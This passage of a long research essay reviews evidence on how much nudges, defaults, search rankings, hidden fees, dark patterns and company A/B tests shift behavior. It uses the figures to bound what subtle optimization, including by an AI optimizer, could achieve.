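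The spread is much smaller in a narrower pool of studies. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 144 estimates from 91 field studies. The studies tested ways to get people to save energy, recycle or drive less without paying them. The average effect was d = 0.093 in the desired direction before correction and zero after it, and the data favored a zero average over any other by 63 to 1. The spread was only 0.04, so one intervention in twenty would have an effect above about 0.07, or 3 percentage points on an evenly split choice.

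This result depends heavily on the method. Almost all the weight went to PET, which can overcorrect. With selection models alone, the average was 0.064 and the evidence was inconclusive. The evidence was also inconclusive for the 11 estimates that the data set classifies as nudges, whose corrected average was 0.17. The remaining estimates concern information, appeals, pledges and similar efforts.

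In the reanalysis, the average effect before correction was 0.28 in studies whose participants had chosen to take part and 0.04 in studies of people who had not. Subtle optimization usually reaches people who have not chosen to take part, so the smaller figure is the better guide to unnoticed influence.

### Every trial from two government nudge units

Complete trial records make it unnecessary to estimate unpublished results statistically. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained such records for two teams that test nudges for US governments: the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which works with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which worked mainly with cities. Most of the nudges were letters, postcards or emails, such as a simpler, more personal email asking members of the armed forces to rejoin a savings plan. DellaVigna and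 Linos included only randomized trials with a yes-or-no outcome, excluded defaults and payments, and applied the same rules to trials in academic journals.

| | Nudge units | Academic journals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 126 | 26 |
| Nudges tested | 241 | 74 |
| People | 23.5 million | 505,000 |
| Median number of people per nudge | 10,006 | 484 |
| Share who act without the nudge | 17.3% | 26.0% |
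| Average effect (percentage points) | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Median effect (percentage points) | 0.5 | 4.1 |

The average effect in journal-published trials is six times the average in government trials. The government average, 1.4 percentage points on a base of 17.3%, is a standardized effect (d) of about 0.04. Maier and colleagues reached the same figure by a different method, although the studies they pooled also included defaults.

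The journal trials were so small that the typical one could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, compared with 0.8 points in the government trials. Let M stand for this smallest detectable effect. The lines that best fit the two sets of results are roughly

journals: effect = 0.1 + 1.05 × M,

nudge units: effect = 1.0 + 0.2 × M.

In the journals, reported effects rise almost one for one with the imprecision of the trial, as we would expect if journals published small trials only when they happened to find large effects. A perfectly precise trial would show an effect of about 1 point or less in either group, though the journal figure is very uncertain.

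The journal results also drop off suddenly below the threshold for significance, which is a sign of selective publication. The strongest result passed the threshold by less than one standard error in nine papers, and fell short by less than one in only two. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials without a significant result were one-tenth as likely to be published. Without this selection, the journal average would be 3.9 points instead of 8.7, so selective publication explains 60–70% of the gap. The 3.9 estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points because so few papers are near the threshold. Most of the remaining gap comes from the kinds of nudges tested. For example, academics more often approached people in person, which works better than sending a letter.

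Data Colada found another source of inflation. The three largest journal effects all came from one study in a Swedish supermarket (*Meaningless Means #2*, 2022). The share of banana buyers who chose organic apparently tripled, from 25% to 76%, when someone dressed as an employee told them organic bananas cost no more than other brands. The study compared these shoppers with the previous week's sales instead of a randomized control group. Leaving the paper out lowers the journal average from 8.7 to 6.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos accepted the lower figure but replied that it is still far above 1.4.

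The average also hides large differences between types of nudge.

| Type of nudge | Nudge units (percentage points) | Academic journals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Framing and formatting | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| Social cues | 0.9 | 13.8 |
| Reminders and planning prompts | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Choice design, such as requiring an active choice | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| Any nudge by email | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Any nudge on a website | 0.0 | 6.2 |

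Framing and formatting most resemble what an AI system does when it tunes an email or a page. In the government trials, they changed what 1.4 in every 100 people did. The seven website nudges had no effect on average, although seven is too few to generalize from. Choice design had a much larger effect because it changes the decision people face as well as how that decision is presented.

The units kept every result, so selective publication did not affect the spread of these effects. A quarter of the 241 nudges had measured effects above 1.4 percentage points. Nearly all fell between −2 and +8 points, and the few above that range included reminders to pay a sewer bill and emails suggesting automatic payment of city bills. About 8 points is therefore a reasonable upper bound for the effect of one change to a message. Luck probably inflated the highest measured effects, which would make this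 bound generous.

DellaVigna and Linos regard their 1.4-point estimate as a likely minimum for what behavioral science can do. Agencies rarely let nudge units change defaults, an agency can adopt the best version from a trial instead of the average one, and later designs can build on earlier successes. An automated optimizer also selects the best versions and builds on them, and it can repeat this cycle far more often than a city government can. But repetition helps only if better versions exist and the tests are large enough to identify them.

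### Dozens of nudges on one population

Megastudies can show how much an optimizer would gain by choosing well in one setting, which trials of different nudges on different people cannot. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a megastudy as a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at the same time, on one population and with one objectively measured outcome.

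The best-known megastudy tested ways to get members of a fitness chain to exercise more. According to *Megastudies*, a review of the method for vaccination research, 30 scientists working in small teams designed 54 programs and tested them on 61,293 people. The most successful program offered small rewards for coming back after a missed workout. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* reports that it raised weekly visits by up to 27%. This is a large relative increase, but the program was not a pure nudge, because the rewards changed what members got for going. A program that changed only the wording of a message would probably have achieved less.

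Another megastudy compared 22 text-message reminders about flu shots among 689,693 Walmart pharmacy customers, according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*. The most effective approaches included telling people that a shot was "waiting" for them and sending more than one reminder. This study is much closer to subtle optimization because the vaccine and its price stayed the same.

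The winner's curse applies to both experiments, but more to the gym trial. The pharmacy trial had about 30,000 people per message. If a third of them got vaccinated and all 22 messages worked equally well, the best would still appear about half a percentage point better than the average. The gym trial had only about 1,100 people per program. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, luck alone would put the best of 54 equally good programs more than 3 points ahead of the average. The gym trial counted visits instead, so that figure doesn't apply directly, but part of the 27% is probably luck.

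Testing on this scale is necessary because experts can't reliably pick the winner in advance. A 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues concludes that experts find it hard to predict how well a nudge will work, even when they know the population, the setting and the details of the design. In a survey by DellaVigna and Linos, the median academic expected the government nudges to have an average effect of 4 points, almost three times the true figure. People who design nudges for a living expected 1.95 points, so practical experience helps in predicting the typical effect. Choosing among specific messages is harder, as shown by Meta's email test, where the prediction model's first choice performed poorly.

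The nudge that does best in a trial can have a smaller effect when an organization uses it more widely, even if the trial measured its effect correctly. Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) find in *Scaling Nudges* that nudges tend to work less well on people with little motivation to act than on people with moderate motivation. Measured effects also shrink when researchers count the outcome broadly. A pharmacy's text message may bring in people who would otherwise have been vaccinated at their doctor's office, so the pharmacy records a gain while the total number of vaccinated people hardly changes. Online shops face the same problem when they count clicks on a new button, because some of those customers would have bought the product anyway by another route.

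## Presentation changes with large effects: defaults, ranking, hidden fees and obstacles

The bound of about 8 percentage points from the government trials applies to letters, emails and postcards. A company that controls the whole choice also decides what happens if the customer does nothing, which product comes first, when the full price appears and how much work it takes to refuse. Experiments on these decisions are the strongest evidence for a high upper bound.

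### Defaults

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Changing it can be as simple as asking people to tick a box if they do not want to be organ donors, rather than if they do. Countries that use the first form have donor rates in the high nineties (percent), far higher than the rates in countries that use the second. But countries also differ in other ways, so controlled comparisons are better evidence.

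*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 comparisons between people who had to opt in and people who had to opt out, covering 73,675 people in total. The average effect was d = 0.68. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points. The effects varied widely. The default significantly raised uptake in 46 comparisons, made no clear difference in ten and significantly lowered it in two.

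The usual correction for unpublished studies raised the average to 0.80, because the seemingly missing studies had large effects. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much between studies. Maier's group found much lower corrected averages for structure nudges, which include defaults, so 27 points may be too high for a typical default.

People may keep a default because they read it as a recommendation, treat it as something they already have, or want to save effort. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo, and also in consumer choices. In the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, defaults had a larger effect on people who decided quickly, and little or none on people who took longer.

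### Automatic enrolment in pensions

Pension plans provide the longest record of what happens after a default takes effect. Many US employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account into which workers pay part of their wages. Under automatic enrolment, workers contribute unless they opt out. In *For Better or For Worse*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues found participation above 85% at three firms that had introduced automatic enrolment.

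Without automatic enrolment, participation starts lower but rises. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that about 55% of workers hired before automatic enrolment began had joined by their second month, and 80% by their twentieth. Much of the early gap therefore comes from automatic enrolment signing up people who would have joined later anyway.

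In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) measured how much savings rose when nine firms introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 workers hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Their full calculation gave an average gain of 0.6% of income, compared with 2.6% when they extrapolated from workers' first year, as early research did.

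Workers who had to opt in raised their contributions faster and closed much of the gap. Workers also accepted automatic increases less often than earlier research had suggested. At 21 firms that used them, only 43% of workers accepted the first increase and 29% the third. Many workers changed jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and departing workers cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts.

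Because nine firms are a small sample, Choi and colleagues recalculated the result using the higher acceptance rates in plans run by Vanguard, a large plan administrator. This raised the estimate for the five firms with automatic increases by 0.4% of income, which left it far below the earlier estimates.

The economist Taha Choukhmane calculates that an opt-out cost of about $250 is enough to explain why workers stay with the default. Earlier studies put the cost in the thousands of dollars. His figure is lower because workers in his model can make up for missed contributions later, so they lose little by accepting a poor default for a while.

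### The default search engine

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on defaults with 2,354 desktop internet users in the US. A browser extension recorded their searches for two months after the experiment began. The researchers offered one group of Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. After the two days, nobody told them to keep Bing or to switch back.

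Bing's share among those who had accepted was 66% a week after the change, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Since 81% had accepted, about 37% of the Google users who received the offer were still using Bing after two months. When the researchers simply asked another group of Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing.

In the exit survey, 38% of the people who stayed with Bing said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy. By that count, about 16 of every 100 people who received the offer stayed only because of inertia.

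A simple model shows what limits the effect of a default. Suppose a share a of people never attend to the setting, and a share p of the others prefer option A. If switching is free for people who pay attention, then

share choosing A when A is the default = a + (1 − a)p,

share choosing A when B is the default = (1 − a)p.

The difference equals a, the share of inattentive users, whatever people prefer. Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching costs are negligible and that 34% of users are persistently inattentive, which would put the effect at 34 percentage points. Their full model, in which people can also learn to like Bing, predicts that making Bing the default on every browser would raise its market share by 39 points.

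Participants in this experiment changed the setting themselves, so they knew about it. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes a study in progress in which a small program on people's iPhones changes it for them. The effect of defaults matters for antitrust policy because Google spends $26 billion a year to secure default positions. In 2024, a US court found that Google had unlawfully monopolized online search. In September 2025, the court limited default agreements to one year but did not ban the payments.

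### Position in a list

Products at the top of a list get more clicks partly because websites put the best products there. Separating the effect of position from that of quality requires shuffling the list, which the travel site Expedia did for some users in 2012 and 2013. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analyzed 166,036 hotel searches from that period, about a third of which had returned hotels in random order.

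In the shuffled lists, a hotel in the first five places was about 6 percentage points more likely to get a click than a similar hotel below twentieth place, a large difference given that people clicked on only about 4% of the hotels they saw. But once someone had clicked on a hotel, its position had no measurable effect on whether they booked it, so position affected which hotels people looked at but not how much they liked them.

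Expedia's advertisements helped to show why. The site often reserved certain positions in the list for discount offers on unnamed hotels, which moved the hotels below them down one position without changing the hotels' order. People clicked less on hotels that had moved down. Ursu concludes that a low position makes a hotel harder to find but does not make people think worse of it.

A hotel's position in the list can have a large effect on its own sales but a much smaller one on the site's total, because most of the sales it gains would otherwise have gone to other hotels. In Ursu's simulation, an order based on customers' estimated preferences raised total bookings by at least 2.55% compared with Expedia's own order. The data include only searches with at least one click, so they provide little information about people who gave up on a badly ordered list. They also cover only single searches,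 so they cannot be used to determine whether the effect lasts.

A search engine can also favor its own services. *Design of Search Engine Services* (2013) compares similar searches in which Google did or did not display its flight search tool prominently. Prominent placement raised clicks on paid advertisements by more than half and reduced clicks on ordinary results by about the same number.

### Search results and undecided voters

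In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on whether the order of search results could change votes. Participants looked up candidates on a mock search engine that placed pages favoring one candidate at the top. According to AcaWiki's *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, the researchers found that biased results could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more.

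Four of the experiments used an Australian election that was already over. As Communications of the ACM points out, the participants were Americans who did not know the candidates. They had little besides the search results to judge them by, whereas actual voters also hear from news media, parties and friends.

The fifth experiment tested 2,150 undecided voters during a national election in India. According to Brookings' *Can search results swing an election*, biased search results made them about 12% more likely to favor the promoted candidate, and 99.3% were unaware of the manipulation. If the 12% is a relative increase and each of the three main candidates began with the support of a third of the participants, the shift was about 4 percentage points. The Daily Dot notes that the effect was much smaller than in the laboratory, and that across the experiments it was strongest among people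 who knew least about the candidates.

Brookings also objects to extrapolating from these results to whole elections. The calculation assumes that every undecided voter is equally easy to influence, but many voters don't use search engines to learn about candidates. Participants also gave their preferences right after searching, so the experiments don't measure how much of the shift would last until election day.

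Epstein and Ji Li later extended the method to opinions on other subjects in a close replication, *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024). A replication that shares an author with the original is weaker support than an independent one, as the priming experiments showed. The result from India is the best guide to a real election, but a shift of 4 points among undecided voters is much smaller across the whole electorate. If a tenth of voters are undecided and all of them see the biased results, the electorate shifts by 0.4 points.

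### Fees that appear at checkout

In August 2015, the online ticket marketplace StubHub still included all fees in its listed prices. For ten days, it showed half of its US visitors prices without the fees of roughly 15%, which it added only at checkout. Several million people took part. In *Price Salience and Product Choice*, Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) report that visitors who saw the fees only at checkout spent almost 21% more and were 14% more likely to buy than those who saw full prices from the start.

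The lower prices led more people to choose a ticket. Many left when the fee appeared, but enough stayed for sales to rise. Buyers also spent about 5% more per purchase, partly because they had chosen better seats while comparing prices without the fee. Going back to compare full prices would have taken more work, since each total appeared only at checkout.

Experience with the site weakened the effect but did not remove it.

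| Earlier visits to the site | Increase in spending | Increase in the chance of buying |
|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 21.5% | 15.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 10 or more | 15.1% | 10.2% |

These are relative lifts, and StubHub did not disclose its actual purchase rate. If 5% of visitors normally bought a ticket, a 14% lift would raise the rate to 5.7%, a d of about 0.03. Although this lift is among the largest in a well-run commercial experiment, it would change the behavior of only 0.7% of visitors.

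Hiding fees until checkout does not always increase sales. Blake and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema, which hid a surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people started a purchase, but more also dropped out, and the two effects canceled out. The result probably differs from StubHub's because a cinema customer usually has one film in mind, while a StubHub customer compares many tickets.

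After its experiment, StubHub began showing fees late in the purchase process across the whole site. In August 2024, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued the company over hidden fees and other manipulative designs, such as countdown timers, according to Deceptive Design, a website about manipulative interfaces.

### Obstacles to saying no

A "dark pattern" is an interface whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express their real preferences, or manipulate them into acting. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested such designs by offering survey participants a data protection and identity theft plan. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers charged no one and explained the deception afterwards.

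One group could easily accept or decline the plan. A second saw a mild dark pattern that made declining more awkward, and a third saw an aggressive one with more obstacles. Some people abandoned the survey instead of answering, so Strahilevitz (2022) also gives acceptance rates that count them as refusals.

| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% | 11% |
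| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

The adjusted figures are better for an upper bound, because a customer who leaves a website has not bought anything. With the adjustment, the effect was 14 points for the mild design and 26 for the aggressive one. The experiment ended before anyone could notice a bill or cancel a subscription, so it did not measure how long the effect would last. People answering a survey may also be more willing to accept an offer than people spending their money at home.

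A second experiment tested the techniques separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal worked best, while messages urging people to act now did not raise sales. In both experiments, the plan's price did not affect how many people accepted it once dark patterns were in use. If people had weighed the plan's benefits against its cost, a higher price should have put some of them off.

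### Effort, attention and weak preferences

The most effective of these designs leave people's tastes largely unchanged. They exploit the effort it takes to look further down a list or refuse an offer, prices that are missing when people compare options, or settings that nobody checks. This helps explain why they change behavior much more than reworded messages, which have to make people want to act.

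These changes shift behavior more easily when people's preferences are weak. In the search engine experiment, offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31%, so many of them must have cared very little which engine they used. An offer of $25 raised the share to 74%, and the rest stayed with Google. Similarly, voters who knew the least about the candidates shifted the most.

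But these designs can also affect people with strong preferences. Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing the default everywhere would leave the average user worse off by $73 a year, because many people would keep using Bing even though they strongly prefer Google. In the dark-pattern experiment, 89% of people declined the plan under the neutral design, so the obstacles must have worked on many who would otherwise have refused.

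A shift of 30 to 40 percentage points is therefore plausible for a single choice that a company fully controls. But an optimizer can't keep adding shifts of that size, because each choice has only one default and one top place in the list. A company that already uses both to its advantage has little left to gain from them.

### Who notices, and who changes course

Only some of these effects count as subtle optimization. Ranking fits best, since almost nobody in the Indian experiment noticed the bias. Fees disclosed late fit only partly, because every buyer sees the fee before paying, though few are likely to realize that they chose a more expensive seat because the fee was missing from the list.

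With defaults, too, people recognize the influence only some of the time. A person who overlooks a pre-ticked box will not name it later as a reason for the choice. But many of the people who stayed with Bing readily said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy, so they understood how the default had affected them.

Only the milder obstacles are subtle. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that the aggressive design provoked a strong backlash and the mild one did not. The 26-point effect therefore came from open pressure, and 14 points is the better figure for a design that people tolerate. *Designed to Deceive*, UChicago Computer Science's account of newer experiments by Strahilevitz and others, reports that recognizing the tricks may not be enough to resist them.

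Whether people reverse a choice seems to depend on how often they face it again. People use search engines every day, and more than half of the Google users who had accepted Bing as their default switched back within two months. Workers can adjust their pension contributions for years. Concert ticket buyers have no such chance to revise their choice, and Blake and colleagues found no sign that they held the late fees against StubHub. Over the following year, buyers who had seen the fees late were about 3% less likely to stop using the site than people who had seen the full price from the start.

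## A/B tests at technology companies

StubHub tested showing its fees late in the purchase on several million people, an ordinary sample size for a technology company. Microsoft alone now runs about 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to Kohavi and colleagues. Companies often test the same changes an AI optimizer would try, such as a new color, a longer headline or a different order of results. These tests are the best available record of how such changes affect people who don't know they are in an experiment.

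### How a company test runs

In *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013), Ron Kohavi described how Microsoft tests new search engine features on a platform he helped build. A feature often goes first to a small group, then to a randomly chosen 10% or so of users, whom the company compares with users who still see the old version. In 2013, more than 250 tests ran on a typical day, and almost every user was in about 15 of them. The platform looked for tests that interfered with each other and automatically shut down tests that did serious damage.

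Bing's tests covered about 20 million users on average and typically lasted a week, as Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) report in *A/B Testing*. Companies prefer to test in whole weeks because effects often vary with the day of the week.

Samples this large make small effects detectable. If two groups both buy at a rate of 5%, chance typically produces a difference of about 0.01 percentage points between them with 10 million users per version, compared with about 0.3 points with 10,000 visitors per version, as in the button example at the start. The larger test can reliably detect a relative lift of about half a percent.

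Company tests also avoid some of the problems of laboratory studies. Users click and pay as they normally would, and no experimenter is present to influence them, as one may have done in the walking experiments. The company has records of its failed tests, so it can include them when it calculates an average.

A surprisingly large effect is often the first sign that random assignment has broken down. The Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, once tested rounded corners on its donation request box and estimated an effect of −15%. The staff found this implausible and asked an outside statistician to look. Half of the users should have seen the new box throughout the test, but a software bug had made the recorded share drift between 50% and 100%.

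### The rounded buttons

In 2023, Dipayan Biswas, Annika Abell and Roger Chacko reported in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that rounded shapes make people click more. In their A/B test on a startup's website, visitors clicked the "Contact Us" button in 32 of 445 visits when the design was square and in 53 of 474 when it was rounded, a lift of 55%. Two laboratory studies, with 104 and 65 participants, found lifts of 46% and 108%.

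The article also described a field study with Google advertisements, but Google chooses who sees each ad, so the two groups were not random. The split was meant to be even, but the rounded ads appeared 65,495 times and the angular ones 83,331 times.

Kohavi and colleagues did not believe the 55% figure. They repeated the comparison on the website of the SeaWorld theme park in Orlando and on two shopping sites of the Norwegian retailer Coop, Obs (general goods) and Obs-BYGG (building supplies). SeaWorld changed the buttons throughout its site for six weeks. Coop changed only the add-to-cart button, for 16 weeks.

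| Test | Sample | Clicked, square | Clicked, rounded | Lift | Probability of so large a difference by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 article | 919 visits | 7.19% | 11.18% | 55% | 3.7% |
| SeaWorld | 2.90 million users | 47.13% | 47.21% | 0.16% | 20% |
| Obs-BYGG | 2.25 million users | 5.43% | 5.45% | 0.29% | 60% |
| Obs | 1.95 million users | 10.07% | 10.14% | 0.73% | 9% |

None of the three new results is statistically significant, and neither is their combined lift of 0.21%. A consultancy's tests on two other shopping sites, with more than 160,000 users each, found lifts of 0.68% and 0.07%.

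The new tests also give upper bounds on the effect. Their 95% confidence intervals extend to relative lifts of about 0.4% at SeaWorld, 1.4% at Obs-BYGG and 1.6% at Obs, each less than 0.2 percentage points in absolute terms.

The original 55% lift can be explained without misconduct. The finding rests on 19 clicks, because the rounded button received 53 and would have received 34 at the square button's click rate. In a test of that size, a lift must reach roughly 50% to be statistically significant, so any publishable result would be hugely exaggerated. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if the true lift is 0.21%, a significant positive result from this test would exaggerate it more than 200 times on average.

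The article's three click experiments also narrowly passed the 5% significance threshold, with p-values of 3.7%, 1.1% and 4.5%. A real effect in a test with adequate power would typically give a p-value near 0.5%. A slightly stricter version of the same calculation raises the main result's p-value from 3.7% to 4.9%.

The repetitions were not exact. They used different buttons, and two of them took place in Norway. An exact repetition is impossible because the startup's website no longer exists. But for the original 55% figure to be right, the shape of a button would have to matter dozens of times more on that site than on any of the three large ones. Before the results were known, Kohavi and colleagues polled 87 practitioners who had each been involved in more than ten tests. Their median prediction was a lift of 0.1%, and the highest was 8.2%, far below 55%.

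### How large the effects usually are

The result for the rounded buttons is typical. Kohavi reports that most lifts are under 1%, and other collections of tests show similarly small effects. Kohavi and colleagues cite a later version of Azevedo's study, covering thousands of experiments at Microsoft, in which effects rarely exceeded 0.3%. They also cite a review of 1,001 tests on a commercial testing platform, where the median lift was 0.1% and the average was 2.1%. The average is much higher because a few tests had very large measured lifts, some of which were probably due to chance.

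Most ideas that companies test fail to improve what they were meant to improve. In 2013 Kohavi put the share that succeed at less than a third, and lower still at Bing. A later comparison of several organizations with large testing programs found a median success rate of 10%. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that at that rate, about 22% of statistically significant results are false positives, even when the tests have 80% power.

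The most detailed breakdown by type of change comes from Will Browne and Mike Swarbrick Jones, who analyzed 6,700 tests, mostly from retail and travel sites, for Qubit, a company that sold website personalization. The table combines averages from Qubit's *PwC assures the data and methodology in this industry-first report* (2017) and a later summary, Usa's *Meta-Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*.

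| Change | Average effect on revenue per visitor |
|---|---|
| Scarcity, such as "Only 3 left" | +2.9% |
| Social proof, such as showing what other people buy | +2.3% |
| Urgency, such as a countdown timer | +1.5% |
| Messages to keep visitors from leaving | +1.1% |
| Product recommendations | +0.4% |
| Redesign of a page | +0.2% |
| Color | 0.0% |
| Buttons | −0.2% |
| Navigation | −0.2% |
| Wording of calls to action | −0.3% |

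Only four of the 29 techniques in the study raised revenue per visit by at least 1%, according to Digital Commerce 360. Nine in ten tests changed revenue by less than 1.2% in either direction.

Changes to colors, buttons and the wording of a call to action are the purest examples of subtle optimization, and on average they had no effect. The techniques that worked gave shoppers information about the product or about other shoppers. These are less clear examples of subtle optimization, because true information is a reason to buy that a shopper could name afterwards, and giving false information is lying. The best of these techniques raised revenue by less than 3%.

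The effects of color changes average zero because helpful and harmful colors cancel out, but an optimizer would keep only the helpful ones. The limit of 1.2% on nine tests in ten is therefore more informative than the averages. In a shop where 5% of visitors buy, a 1.2% lift in purchases would raise the rate to 5.06%.

Qubit had a commercial interest in these results because it sold the kind of personalization that outperformed cosmetic changes. The accounting firm PwC checked how Qubit had captured the data and done the calculations. As a seller of optimization software, Qubit had little reason to understate its customers' gains, so the low figures are more credible than high ones would have been.

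The result for urgency is compatible with the dark-pattern experiment, even though messages urging people to act now did not raise sales there. That survey experiment had a few hundred people per design, which is almost certainly too few to detect a lift of 1.5%.

Discounts have larger effects than changes in presentation. *An Empirical Meta-analysis of E-commerce A/B Testing Practices* (Miller and Hosanagar, 2020) covers 2,732 tests by 252 US online retailers. Price promotions and changes to category listing pages had some of the largest effects. Price offers worked best early in a visit, and shipping offers on product and checkout pages. Such offers are not subtle optimization, but they show that the tests could detect larger effects when something of value changed.

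### The rare large win

The best-known exception comes from Bing, where an employee suggested lengthening each advertisement's headline by adding text from the line below it. When Bing tested the idea months later, the results triggered an alarm for gains that look too good to be true, which usually come from a bug such as double billing. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) report in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their handbook on online testing, that the gain was real. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly hurting the key measures of user experience. Bing repeated the test several times over a long period, so luck cannot explain the result.

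In another Bing test, advertisers could add extra links under their ads. Revenue rose, but users' experience got worse, probably because the ads took up more space. Bing then showed fewer ads per search and still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year, with no measurable harm to users.

Azevedo and colleagues analyzed about 1,500 Bing experiments and found that such large successes, though rare, account for much of the total gain. An upper bound on the effect of one change therefore has to allow for them. The 12% increase in advertising revenue at Bing is close to the 14% by which showing fees late raised the chance of buying on StubHub, and both come from tests on very large numbers of people. If 5% of visitors buy, increases of that size add 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points. The conversion is rough for Bing because revenue doesn't measure how many people acted differently.

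An optimizer might find such wins more often by trying more versions. Optimizely, which sells testing software, reports that fewer than 10% of experiments compare four or more versions, and that these have more than twice the impact of a plain A/B test. Some of that advantage is probably real, since a larger set is more likely to contain a good version. But the winner's curse also grows with the number of versions, and companies may write more versions for the pages where they expect to gain the most.

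### Whether wins add up

A company that launches dozens of small improvements would like to know their combined effect. Airbnb's search team, whose 250 tests raised bookings by 6% altogether, would have needed about 20 successes of its average size, 0.3%:

1.003²⁰ ≈ 1.06.

That would be a success rate of about 8%, close to the median of 10% across companies. For a shop with a purchase rate of 5%, the same 6% gain would raise the rate to 5.3%. Some of Airbnb's gain presumably came from showing people homes that suited them better, which is a real improvement in the service. Subtle optimization can therefore account for only part of the 6%.

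Adding up the results of separate tests can overstate their total effect, because the winner's curse inflates each result. *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018), by two Airbnb researchers, develops a statistical correction for such totals. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, shows that the standard method can significantly overstate what a product group has achieved and so send money to the wrong teams.

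A holdout group avoids the problem. The company keeps a small share of users, often 5% or less, on the old version while everyone else gets each new feature as it launches. After some months it compares the two groups once, to measure the combined effect of every launched change, including any interactions between changes and any fading of their effects. Product teams at Facebook and X have run six-month holdouts, according to GrowthBook, another seller of testing software.

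According to GrowthBook, the summed gains from Airbnb's winning A/B tests were twice the gain measured with a holdout group. After correction for the winner's curse, the sum was still 1.3 times the holdout gain.

Several things could explain the remaining excess. GrowthBook names diminishing returns and features that take sales from each other. Martini, an economist formerly at LinkedIn, thinks tests rarely interfere with one another and gives more weight to novelty wearing off. Optimizely's data support fading. Most lifts fall to 80% of their first-month value after a year, although revenue lifts keep 91%. Fading to 80% would by itself make a sum of early results 1.25 times the lasting gain, nearly as much as Airbnb's remaining excess. If Airbnb's 6% is also a plain sum of test results and overshoots by the same factor, the true gain from those 250 tests was closer to 3%.

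### Netflix's 123 tests

Netflix approached the same question without a holdout group. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, reanalyzed 123 past tests of changes inside the product, such as new recommendation algorithms. They divided the users of each test into several parts, picked the winning version using all parts but one, and measured that version's effect on the remaining part. They repeated this with each part left out in turn and averaged the results. Because each winner was measured on users whose data had not been used to choose it, a lucky choice could not inflate the measurement.

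The unadjusted totals were consistently too high. Running more tests does not reduce this error, because each new test adds its own overestimate to the total. Only including more users in each test reduces it, and even at Netflix the number of subscribers limits how far that can go.

A further error arises from what companies measure. Netflix ultimately wants subscribers to stay, but staying takes a long time to observe, so its tests rely on quicker signals such as how much people watch. Suppose the company launches every change that appears to raise viewing. Then

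real gain in staying ∝ A,

apparent gain in staying ∝ A + 2B/M,

where ∝ means "is proportional to", with the same factor in both lines. A measures how far changes that truly raise viewing also truly raise staying. B measures how far the people who watch more also tend to stay longer, whatever version they see. M is the number of users per version. B can be large while A is small, as with clickbait: keen viewers stay longer, but tricking someone into one more click gives them no reason to stay.

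With the illustrative values from Chou and colleagues' simulations and a million users per version, 2B/M equals A, so the apparent gain is twice the real one. With ten million users per version, the apparent gain would be 10% too high.

Chou and colleagues also used their method to compare rules for deciding which version to launch. A rule based on a better quick signal would have increased the total gain from the same 123 tests by an estimated 33%, and Netflix adopted that rule. The estimate is uncertain, since luck alone would produce such an advantage 7% to 9% of the time. If the estimate is right, a company can gain a third more from the same ideas by choosing better among them, and an AI system could improve that choice as well as write better versions. The calculation assumes that the effect of one change does not depend on which others Netflix launched, which Chou and colleagues consider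 reasonable for many modest changes in different parts of the product.

### Tuned products, private data and short tests

A company's A/B test compares a new version with the current one, which may already reflect years of testing. Small gains at Bing or Airbnb therefore don't measure how much the current version already shifts behavior compared with an unoptimized one. The course site from the opening section gained more than 40% from a new page, perhaps because nobody had optimized the old one as thoroughly.

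By a rough calculation, a team that gained 6% every 18 months for ten years would gain about 47% in total, enough to raise a purchase rate from 5% to 7.4%. Gains half as large would total about 22%, raising the rate to 6.1%. Both totals are probably too high for subtle changes alone, because they include real improvements to the product and assume that the team never runs out of good ideas.

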